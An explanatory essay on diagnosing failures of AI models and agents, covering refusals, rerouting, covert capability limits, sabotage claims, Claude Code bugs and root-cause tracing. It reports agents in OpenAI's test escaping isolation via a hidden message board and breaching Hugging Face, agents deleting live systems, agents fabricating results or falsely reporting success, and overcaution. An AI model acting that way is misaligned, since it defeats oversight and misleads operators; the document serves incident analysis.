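Claude sometimes returns an empty reply with the stop reason "end_turn". Anthropic traces many of these to harnesses that insert text right after tool results. The user then appears to speak after every tool call, so Claude ends its turn to match the pattern. The fix is to remove the inserted text. An operator who mistook the empty reply for a refusal would soften the request or complain about over-caution, which wouldn't change the message order. The empty Gemini replies that Chen and colleagues described could mislead an operator in the same way.

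An answer that stops mid-sentence may have reached its length limit or been cut off by a classifier, and the two look the same on screen. If it reached the limit, the operator can raise the limit or ask the model to continue. If a classifier cut it off, Anthropic advises discarding the partial text.

An overload can be reported as a refusal. If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, Anthropic doesn't try it and returns the original refusal. When traffic is heavy, refusals may therefore rise even though the filter is blocking no more requests than before, and an operator could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had made the filter stricter. For customers who use this kind of fallback, the refusal's details can name a model to try directly, which suggests that capacity was the problem.

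### How often filters stop harmless work

To judge whether a block was a mistake, an operator needs to know how often the filter's blocks are wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Since that figure includes correct blocks, mistaken ones affected fewer than 5% of sessions. But the filter's positive predictive value, the share of its blocks that were right, can't be calculated from that figure. If 4 sessions in 100 triggered the filter, anywhere from none to all 4 could have been harmless.

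The average also hides large differences between users. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, so a drug company would have triggered the filter constantly, while a shop's refund agent might never have triggered it.

Anthropic's billing rules roughly indicate which blocks are more reliable. The company charges for refusals without output in biology, competing AI development and the extraction of reasoning, which it says were the categories with few false positives as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cyber or general-harm refusals. Mistakes are presumably more common there, so those refusals may deserve closer human review.

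The model itself can also refuse requests by mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts in areas such as the company's usage policy and users' wellbeing. Yet Anthropic described the same release's classifiers as stricter than ideal. Both assessments come from the company that sells the model, but they suggest that an operator annoyed by Fable 5's refusals would have gained little by urging the model to be more helpful, because the refusals more likely came from the classifier, which runs separately from the model.

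### Limits that users could not see

For its first two days, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that produced no refusal. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Its methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and lightly retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

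An affected developer would have received a normal-looking but worse answer, with nothing to show that it had been limited. The probability that the hidden limit had caused a poor answer could have differed greatly between developers. Suppose every limited answer was poor, and 5% of the others were poor for ordinary reasons. Out of 10,000 average requests, Anthropic would have limited 3, and about 500 others would have received poor answers, so the hidden limit would explain 0.6% of the poor answers. Now suppose all the limited requests came from 0.1% of organisations, which sent an average amount of traffic. Anthropic would then have limited 30% of their requests, and the hidden limit would explain about 90% of their poor answers. Developers could only guess from the subject of their work whether they were in that group.

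*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic argues for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard, Anthropic says, can cover a narrower set of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

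Critics objected that users could no longer trust the answers they got. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that they said a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the covert limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

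The probing argument has some merit, but secrecy gives only partial protection, because a competitor that suspects a limit can compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. A user who doesn't suspect one will build on the weakened answer and may then spend days looking for a fault in their own code.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days. It now visibly routed flagged requests to an older model and gave developers a reason for the refusal. Goldman also quotes the company's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the more open policy could disrupt some harmless work. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

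The same dispute applies in a milder form to every refusal, since attackers see any reason that honest operators are given. Anthropic's current interface is a compromise. In its published examples, the explanation includes the kind of harm but not the passage that triggered the classifier. That is usually enough for an operator to choose between changing the prompt and trying another model, and it reveals less to an attacker about the filter's limits.

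### Rerouting with two possible causes

Providers can also change which model answers. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some sensitive conversations with GPT-4o were going to a different model, and OpenAI then confirmed it, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

A similar case in February 2026 involved coding agents. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it considered its most capable model for cybersecurity, and *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a programme to give vetted users fuller access. A week later, in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user reported that the agent had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs, found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering, and suggested that OpenAI's security checks were the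 cause. A message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, supports this explanation. It told rerouted users to verify their identity to regain access, and promised to notify users when the checks rerouted them.

An operator without such a notice could easily have chosen another explanation. Penligent, a company with a blog about security tools, attributed the switch to GPT-5.2 to high demand and advised checking the account's entitlements and retrying at growing intervals. Retrying would not have lifted a security restriction. But demand and outages can cause rerouting too. GitHub (2026) reported in July that the provider behind GPT-5.3-Codex was returning intermittent errors and that GitHub was automatically rerouting traffic to reduce the impact. Its users could avoid the disruption by selecting another model, without verifying anything. An operator therefore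 needs to know the reason for a switch, which the model's name in a log does not show.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

Five months after the Fable 5 reversal, some users read poor results from Claude as deliberate interference. Pearl's *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (2026) reports that Pietro Schirano, a developer and former Anthropic contractor, accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) describes another developer who compared two image models, one built with Claude after 24,000 training steps and one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. He took the result as evidence that Claude had damaged his code.

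Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work. It said some cases were ordinary mistakes and others looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. The company had also openly limited a few AI research skills while training its newest model, Fable 5.2, so that the model performed about as well as the older Opus 5.5 in those areas. A model that deliberately performed below its ability could produce the same weak results, so the results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

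The most useful evidence comes from changing one possible cause at a time. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) describes experiments in which Claude silently changed several variables between runs after an offhand remark. Breunig largely solved the problem by instructing it to test one change at a time and hold everything else fixed. He had seen similar behaviour from GPT and GLM models, and from models with their guardrails removed, which a safeguard specific to Anthropic would not explain. His account covers only his own work, but he noted that he had yet to see those alleging sabotage publish full traces or reproducible experiments.

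After the researcher Xinya Du corrected an experiment testing the claims, the gap that had suggested sabotage shrank to a statistically insignificant 7%, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026). Anthropic said it had seen the overcaution outside machine-learning work and in models without the new training limits, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026).

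The complaints were not all about the same problem. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, joined in because Claude had interrupted his work on set theory. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he later said he was criticising Anthropic's measures against copying its models. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating platform, described something closer to an unannounced refusal. By his account, Claude appeared to agree to a rule about users' racial preferences, then removed it without reporting the change. If so, Kozloski's engineers would have seen a product that ignored a setting, without any refusal marker or error.

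Schirano's remedy was a tool that sent tasks meant for Claude to OpenAI's or Google's models. That would avoid a restriction that only Anthropic imposes, but if loose instructions caused the trouble, as in Breunig's experiments, it could well reappear with the new model.

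## Faults blamed on the wrong cause

The developers who suspected Claude of sabotage in November 2026 could not check their theories because the cause had not been established. In two earlier incidents that year, the company responsible published a dated account of its own failure, so we can compare what people believed at the time with what investigators found. In one, Anthropic's coding agent got worse for several reasons at once. In the other, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test weeks after staff had first seen signs of trouble.

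### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but, according to Anthropic, did not affect its API.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, to high. The model occasionally thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made medium the default on 4 March. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and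 the company restored the higher default on 7 April. A clearer sign that the model was still thinking might have fixed the apparent freezing, but it would not have shortened the wait or reduced how much of the usage allowance long thinking used.

The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has the reasons for its previous edits on each turn. Anthropic also caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again. The cached copy expires after an hour without activity, and the next request has to process the full text again. To make that request cheaper and faster, Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back. The code it shipped on 26 March also dropped it on every later turn.

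From then on, Claude kept only its latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The missing text also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

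The third change was an instruction to write less. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task needed more. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made Claude's code worse. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Duration | What users noticed |
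|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | Less intelligent work |
| Earlier reasoning dropped every turn | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition, allowances running out |
| Limit on wordiness | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | Worse code |

Only the first two changes overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. But each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together the complaints looked like one broad, erratic decline. The first change may also have lasted beyond 7 April for some users. VentureBeat (2026) describes a changelog entry for that date that restored high effort for business and pay-per-use customers, with no mention of individual subscribers.

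A user could have narrowed down the cause by changing one thing at a time. Raising the effort setting would have undone the first change, and starting a new session would have avoided the second. If Anthropic had weakened the model itself, neither step would have restored it.

### What users suspected and what Anthropic answered

Many users blamed the model or the company's motives. According to VentureBeat, some accused Anthropic of "AI shrinkflation", or charging the same price for a weaker product, and others thought it was weakening Claude at busy times. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes a theory that the company was diverting computing power to Mythos, a more powerful model it was then testing. Users had some reason to be suspicious. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had suffered a series of outages,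 tightened its limits at peak hours and announced fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. In a published analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, she concluded that Claude's reasoning had become much shallower since February and that the agent had stopped reading related code before editing.

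Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April and also posted his reply to Hacker News as bcherny. He said that Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's thinking from the interface in February, which changed only the display. Laurenzo had used Claude to analyse the logs, and Cherny suggested that the analysis had treated hidden thinking as absent. He also pointed to two real changes. The model had set the length of its own thinking since 9 February, and the default effort had dropped to medium in early March, though users could change it back.

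Cherny's objection weakens the estimate of how deeply Claude was thinking. It does less to weaken the evidence that Claude's working habits changed, because a log of tool calls shows whether the agent read a file before editing it, whatever the interface displays. A lower default also could not explain complaints from people who had already turned the effort up. In the Hacker News thread, the report's author described the same trouble at maximum effort, and Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft research manager, saying the same. Those complaints were a clue to a second fault, the bug that discarded reasoning, which had been live for 11 days when Cherny replied.

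When another user reported that Claude rushed to finish even at high effort, bcherny asked for bug reports so that the team could see whether there was a problem or the behaviour was "within variance". Anthropic later said that users' feedback and reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the faults.

The report's author drew a stronger conclusion than the logs could support. In the same thread, they claimed that Anthropic was varying the amount of thinking with server load and had hidden the thinking so that nobody would notice. If that were true, users whose settings stayed the same should have seen quality rise and fall with demand. VentureBeat judged the throttling claims unproven, and Anthropic denied them.

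A widely shared test result was weaker evidence of a degraded model than it seemed. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a hallucination benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had degraded the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active when BridgeMind posted its result.

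Users whose allowances ran out had at least three possible explanations. On 26 March, the day Anthropic shipped the bug, an employee announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Because this announcement could explain the shortage, users had little reason to look for a bug. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also changed how long it cached some text, and one user blamed this for the shortage after analysing nearly 120,000 requests. An employee confirmed the change but denied that it was a step backwards.

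Axios mentions another theory, that users had simply grown used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws. This familiarity may have added to the complaints, but it would have been a poor reason to stop looking for faults.

The three faults may not explain everything either. In Laurenzo's data, the decline began in February, before the first of them. In the thread that bcherny joined, two users described a similar decline when they ran Claude through other harnesses. Changes confined to Anthropic's own products should not have caused that, though these were impressions rather than controlled comparisons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports another possibility that users raised: Claude Code hands some work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and this is visible only in detailed logs.

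Anthropic's explanations also changed over time, which made the last one harder to believe. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company first implied that little was wrong, then presented some changes as improvements for users, and finally admitted to three mistakes. Some customers said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic maintained that the faults had specific technical causes but acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

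The suspicion about computing power had some basis, since medium effort uses less of it and the caching change was also meant to save some. A company can make one change both to speed up a product and to lower costs, but that is very different from secretly weakening the model whenever the servers are busy.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose users normally complain about 2% of sessions, and a bug that affects one session in ten triples the rate in those sessions to 6%. The overall rate rises only to 2.4%, which a team watching the total could easily take for noise.

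Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug at first. It appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour, so a new session tested without a break would not have triggered it. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to diagnose. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. The code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

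A clean test result is evidence that there is no fault only if the test could have caught one. Anthropic's staff often ran a different version of Claude Code from the one customers used, so their good experience was weak evidence that the customers were wrong. The company has since promised that more staff will use the public version.

The instruction about wordiness had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only after the complaints, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

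Anthropic also checked whether an AI reviewer would have caught the caching bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given the faulty code changes and all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than catching the bug originally, because the engineers already knew which changes to examine.

Something similar had happened the year before. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem, which attributed a decline in Claude's performance in August and early September to three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output of several models, and the third came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. Users saw different symptoms at different rates, and Anthropic denied then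 too that it reduced quality to cope with demand.

In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes two reasons Anthropic gave for its slow diagnosis in 2025. Its tests had not captured the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but the tests it had in 2026 still missed all three faults.

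The 2025 faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models, while the 2026 faults were in the harness. Developers who called Claude from their own harness were exposed to the 2025 faults but, by Anthropic's account, not to the 2026 ones. In 2026 Anthropic could quickly rule out the infrastructure, but it then had to search a part of the system where the 2025 case offered little guidance.

### Where faults in agents usually lie

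Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the models themselves were not to blame for the tool's problems in 2026. Bug reports from developers suggest that this is common. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, collected 1,268 posts and code samples about faulty agents from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums. They classified each bug by type, root cause, effect and the part of the agent where it began.

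| Type of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (missing or wrong steps in the code) | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Libraries and outside interfaces | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| Configuration | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Wrong arguments passed to a function | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Prompts | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Model unable to do the task | 5.9% | 2.3% |

By these definitions, the lower effort in Claude Code would probably count as a configuration bug, the discarded reasoning as a logic bug and the limit on wordiness as a prompt bug. These three types together make up about half of the reports on each site. On Stack Overflow, 57.1% of bugs began in the agent's core, which coordinates its planning, memory and tools.

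Some symptoms were useful clues. Two thirds of the agents that looped endlessly had a fault in planning, and 53% of those that forgot earlier conversation had a fault in memory. Claude Code's forgetfulness did come from lost context, so an engineer who checked memory first would have started in the right place. But always blaming memory for forgetting would have been wrong almost half the time.

A description of the symptom was often not enough to classify the failure. Islam and colleagues built an agent to label the posts automatically. On the Hugging Face forum, it matched 39.4% of a human annotator's labels when given only the title and original question. When it was also given the replies, including the one the annotator had marked as the solution, agreement rose to 59.3%. The labels covered details such as the programming language as well as the cause, so these figures measure more than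 diagnosis.

As with Shah and colleagues' sample, these shares do not apply directly to live operations. The posts go up to March 2025, and about 61% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 47% of those on GitHub caused crashes, which developers will often have fixed before release. Operators will probably see more failures like Claude Code's, in which the agent keeps running but performs badly.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

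In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. It intended the agents to work separately, but they shared access to Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages.

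The first sign OpenAI reports noticing came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. These agents were in training rather than in the July test, but the same kind of behaviour later led to the breach.

On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for openings that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

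Heavy activity by the agents then made the package server unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt it. OpenAI reported the weakness to the server's developer, JFrog, on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

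The rebuild happened to erase the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new board and had regained internet access. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server, and it began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says nothing at that point connected this activity to Hugging Face.

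The connection emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had half of the evidence, so they could identify the attacker only by comparing what they had found. They did so 23 days after the port-sweep alert and about eight weeks after the observation in May.

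### Misbehaviour or a weak server

OpenAI may have mistaken misbehaving agents for an infrastructure and security problem. The response to the outage best fits this interpretation. Staff repaired the server, closed a security hole and restarted the tests within three days. These repairs didn't address the agents' willingness to leave the limits of their task, and the agents soon found another way out.

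OpenAI's later findings support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that might be impossible, and rebuilding a server did not change that.

The reading fits the earlier alert less well, because the responders on 27 June found the right cause. They traced the sweep to the agents, not to a human intruder or a broken network, and even identified the message board. But they misjudged how serious the sweep was and whether to stop the run.

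Their decision also looks more reasonable without hindsight, because scanning is expected in a hacking test. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents go beyond their limits in 2 of every 100 such tests and always set off a scanning alert when they do. If half of the other 98 tests set off the same alert, there will be 51 alerts, and only about 4% of them will come from agents that went beyond their limits.

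The message board should have carried more weight as evidence. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, so they had little reason to leave each other notes in an ordinary run. If notes appeared in both of the tests that went wrong and in only one of the other 98, two of the three tests with notes would be real failures. The real rates are unknown, but in a hacking test, a scan is much less surprising than agents cooperating in secret.

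One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know it existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. When deciding whether to restart the tests, those leaders therefore knew that agents had taken over a server but not that agents in separate runs had been sharing what they learned. Knowing both facts would have given them a much stronger reason to keep the tests switched off.

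OpenAI adds that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team will ask how an intruder got in and how to block that route. An alignment team, which studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, is more likely to ask why the agent tried to get out and whether it will try again. The July response dealt mainly with the security questions. OpenAI now plans to involve both kinds of specialist in such incidents and to require them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

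The 17 July message to Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI treated itself as a possible victim, a natural first thought for a customer, and may not have considered another explanation. This could be fixation, in which people hold on to a first diagnosis despite new evidence, but the evidence linking the two incidents didn't reach responders until three days later.

These judgements depend largely on OpenAI's own description of what its staff knew. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May observation, the June alert and the decision to restart. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed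 the company over the incident, so it also has reason to choose its words carefully.

### User error or AI error at Amazon

People who agree on roughly what happened can still disagree about which part of it was the cause. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

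Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

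The two accounts are compatible, because the permissions let the agent delete the environment and the agent chose to do it. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the misconfigured role was a fault that could have lain dormant until something made use of it. "User error" refers to that existing fault, and "AI error" to the choice that triggered the outage. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes the outage to a malfunction of the AI system.

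The more useful label depends on what would prevent the next outage. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would help whether a person or an agent proposed the deletion. The Financial Times had reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. But if Kiro tends to delete things when a smaller repair would do, correcting one engineer's permissions leaves the same risk wherever someone has good reason to give Kiro broad access.

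Amazon's comparison of Kiro with other tools is only partly convincing. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an experienced engineer might have seen that this would take down a live service. An ordinary script would have deleted it only if someone had written that step. To judge how much the agent contributed to the failure, an investigator would need Kiro's instructions, its trace and a rough estimate of how often engineers given the same problem choose the same drastic fix. Amazon's public statement includes none of these.

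Both sides had reasons to favour their own version. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of the company's push to use AI tools. The two sides also disagreed about how many outages there had been. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon. It therefore doesn't belong in a count of AI-related outages at AWS, but its cause is still relevant to how often Amazon's agents cause trouble.

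## What an agent's own account and its logs reveal

To find out how much Kiro contributed to Amazon's outage, an investigator would start with its trace. Operators can often get a short account more quickly by asking the agent what it did and why the job failed. But that account is generated text, and it can be wrong on both points.

### How an agent comes to give a false account

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier copy, would not work. He tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding records by hand when Replit still had them.

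A statement like that is a prediction about infrastructure rather than a report of something the agent did. The agent can support it only by looking up the backup settings or attempting a restore, and either step would appear in the trace. If neither appears, the operator should treat the statement as a guess, however confident it sounds.

An agent can falsely report success without intending to mislead. The model writes its closing message only from the text in its context. Suppose the payment tool replies "request accepted" and the bank rejects the refund a minute later. The rejection never enters the context, so the model will probably write that the refund is complete. A harness can cause the same error by cutting off a long tool result before the line that reports the failure, or by summarizing the conversation so that "tried to refund" becomes "refunded".

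*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to diagnose failed runs in a simulated online shop, includes an excerpt from the end of one such run. The agent issued refunds for late deliveries, emailed the customer and closed the job with a summary that began by saying it had handled the ticket. Every tool call in the excerpt returned "ok", but the run failed the shop's final check because the required email was missing or incomplete. Each "ok" meant only that a tool had run, not that the customer had received the right message.

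An agent may be slow to question a mistake once it has entered the agent's own reasoning. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, who varied only the apparent source of wrong claims in mathematics and logic problems. Models explicitly corrected the same words 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when they appeared as the model's own earlier thought. The experiment tested single claims in puzzles, not reports about payments, but the result suggests that asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is a weak check. Giving the claim to a fresh session as somebody else's statement may work better.

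An agent that is asked to explain a failure can reread the trace, but it has no log of the computation that produced each step. It therefore has to reconstruct its reasons for an earlier choice. If the trace contains one conspicuous error message, the agent may well name that error as the cause, even if the job would have failed without it.

Some agents go further and make up a result. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or sources that did not match the request. Agents built on 11 models typically guessed the answer, used a different source or fabricated a file without telling the user. Instructions in the prompt reduced this only somewhat. An invented file is harder to catch than a false sentence, because an operator who checks whether the file exists will find it. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that one of its agents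 had denied an action it had taken.

People disagree about whether to call this "deception", because the tests show that the agent hid a failure but not why. The reason matters more to a company deciding whether to keep using the model than to the on-call engineer, who has to check the payment service's records either way.

An agent's report of success is weaker evidence when failed jobs often produce one too. Suppose that 10 of 100 refund jobs fail, and that the agent reports success for all 90 good jobs and 6 of the failed ones, and reports failure for the other 4. An engineer who reads "the refund is complete" should lower the probability of failure only from 10% to about 6%. A report of failure is much stronger evidence, because in this example all four come from jobs that failed.

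### Finding the decisive error

A trace lets the operator compare the agent's account with its tool calls, but it doesn't identify the fault. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent's bad early decision may have no visible consequence until many steps later.

Researchers call the step they are looking for the decisive error. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, a study of failed coding agents, give the usual definition. Let $Z$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A step is decisive if some replacement for it, with all the preceding steps unchanged, would have led to a run with $Z = 0$. The earliest decisive error is the first such step:

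$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{some replacement for step } t \text{ leads to } Z = 0\,\}$$

Read literally, this criterion would often pick the first step, because replacing that step with a sufficiently helpful one could make almost any run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracing failures, avoids the problem by counting only steps that were themselves mistaken. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' study marked a step only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, not while it was still exploring several.

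Deng and colleagues give an example from a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table correctly at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table. As a result, the answer given at step 19 was five films instead of six. Someone who checked only step 19 would find an accurate report of the comparison and miss the error made at step 16.

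An invented trace shows how the search works. A customer has written to the shop because a €200 lamp arrived broken.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the customer's email | Broken lamp, refund requested |
| 2 | Searches the customer's orders | Order 118, lamp, €200; order 181, desk, €350 |
| 3 | Notes which order to refund | "181" |
| 4 | Reads the refund policy | Full refund for broken goods |
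| 5 | Calls the payment tool for order 181 | €350 paid |
| 6 | Reports to the engineer | "The refund is complete" |

The next morning, the accounts show a €350 refund for a desk that nobody complained about. The agent's first mistake was at step 3, where it mixed up two similar order numbers. But the engineer will look at step 5, where the money left, and may blame the payment tool, even though it paid exactly what the agent had requested.

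That is still only a reading of the trace. To test it, the engineer can restore a copy of the system to its state just before step 3, put in the right order number and let the same agent carry on. Because a model may choose differently each time, the engineer should repeat this several times. There should also be a control, in which the agent continues from the original, wrong note, since it might notice the mistake by itself on a second try. Canale and Soulis score diagnoses in this way. They run five continuations of each kind and subtract one success rate from the other, and they call the difference causal repair. For the lamp, the results might look like this:

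| Step replaced | Successes with the correction | Successes with the original step | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the order number | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| 5, the payment | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +100 points |
| 6, the final report | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

Correcting the final report changes nothing, so the false report did not cause the wrong payment. Correcting the payment at step 5 has the largest effect, even though the mistake happened at step 3. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their measure gives high scores to steps where a repair is effective, and that such a step need not be the earliest cause. The shop can act on both steps. A clearer order search would make the mistake at step 3 less likely, and comparing the payment with the customer's request at step 5 would catch it, along with wrong amounts from other causes.

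As a control, Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at a random step and replayed the agent's own action. Without any correction, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An engineer who changed a step, reran the job once and saw it work could easily credit the change with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

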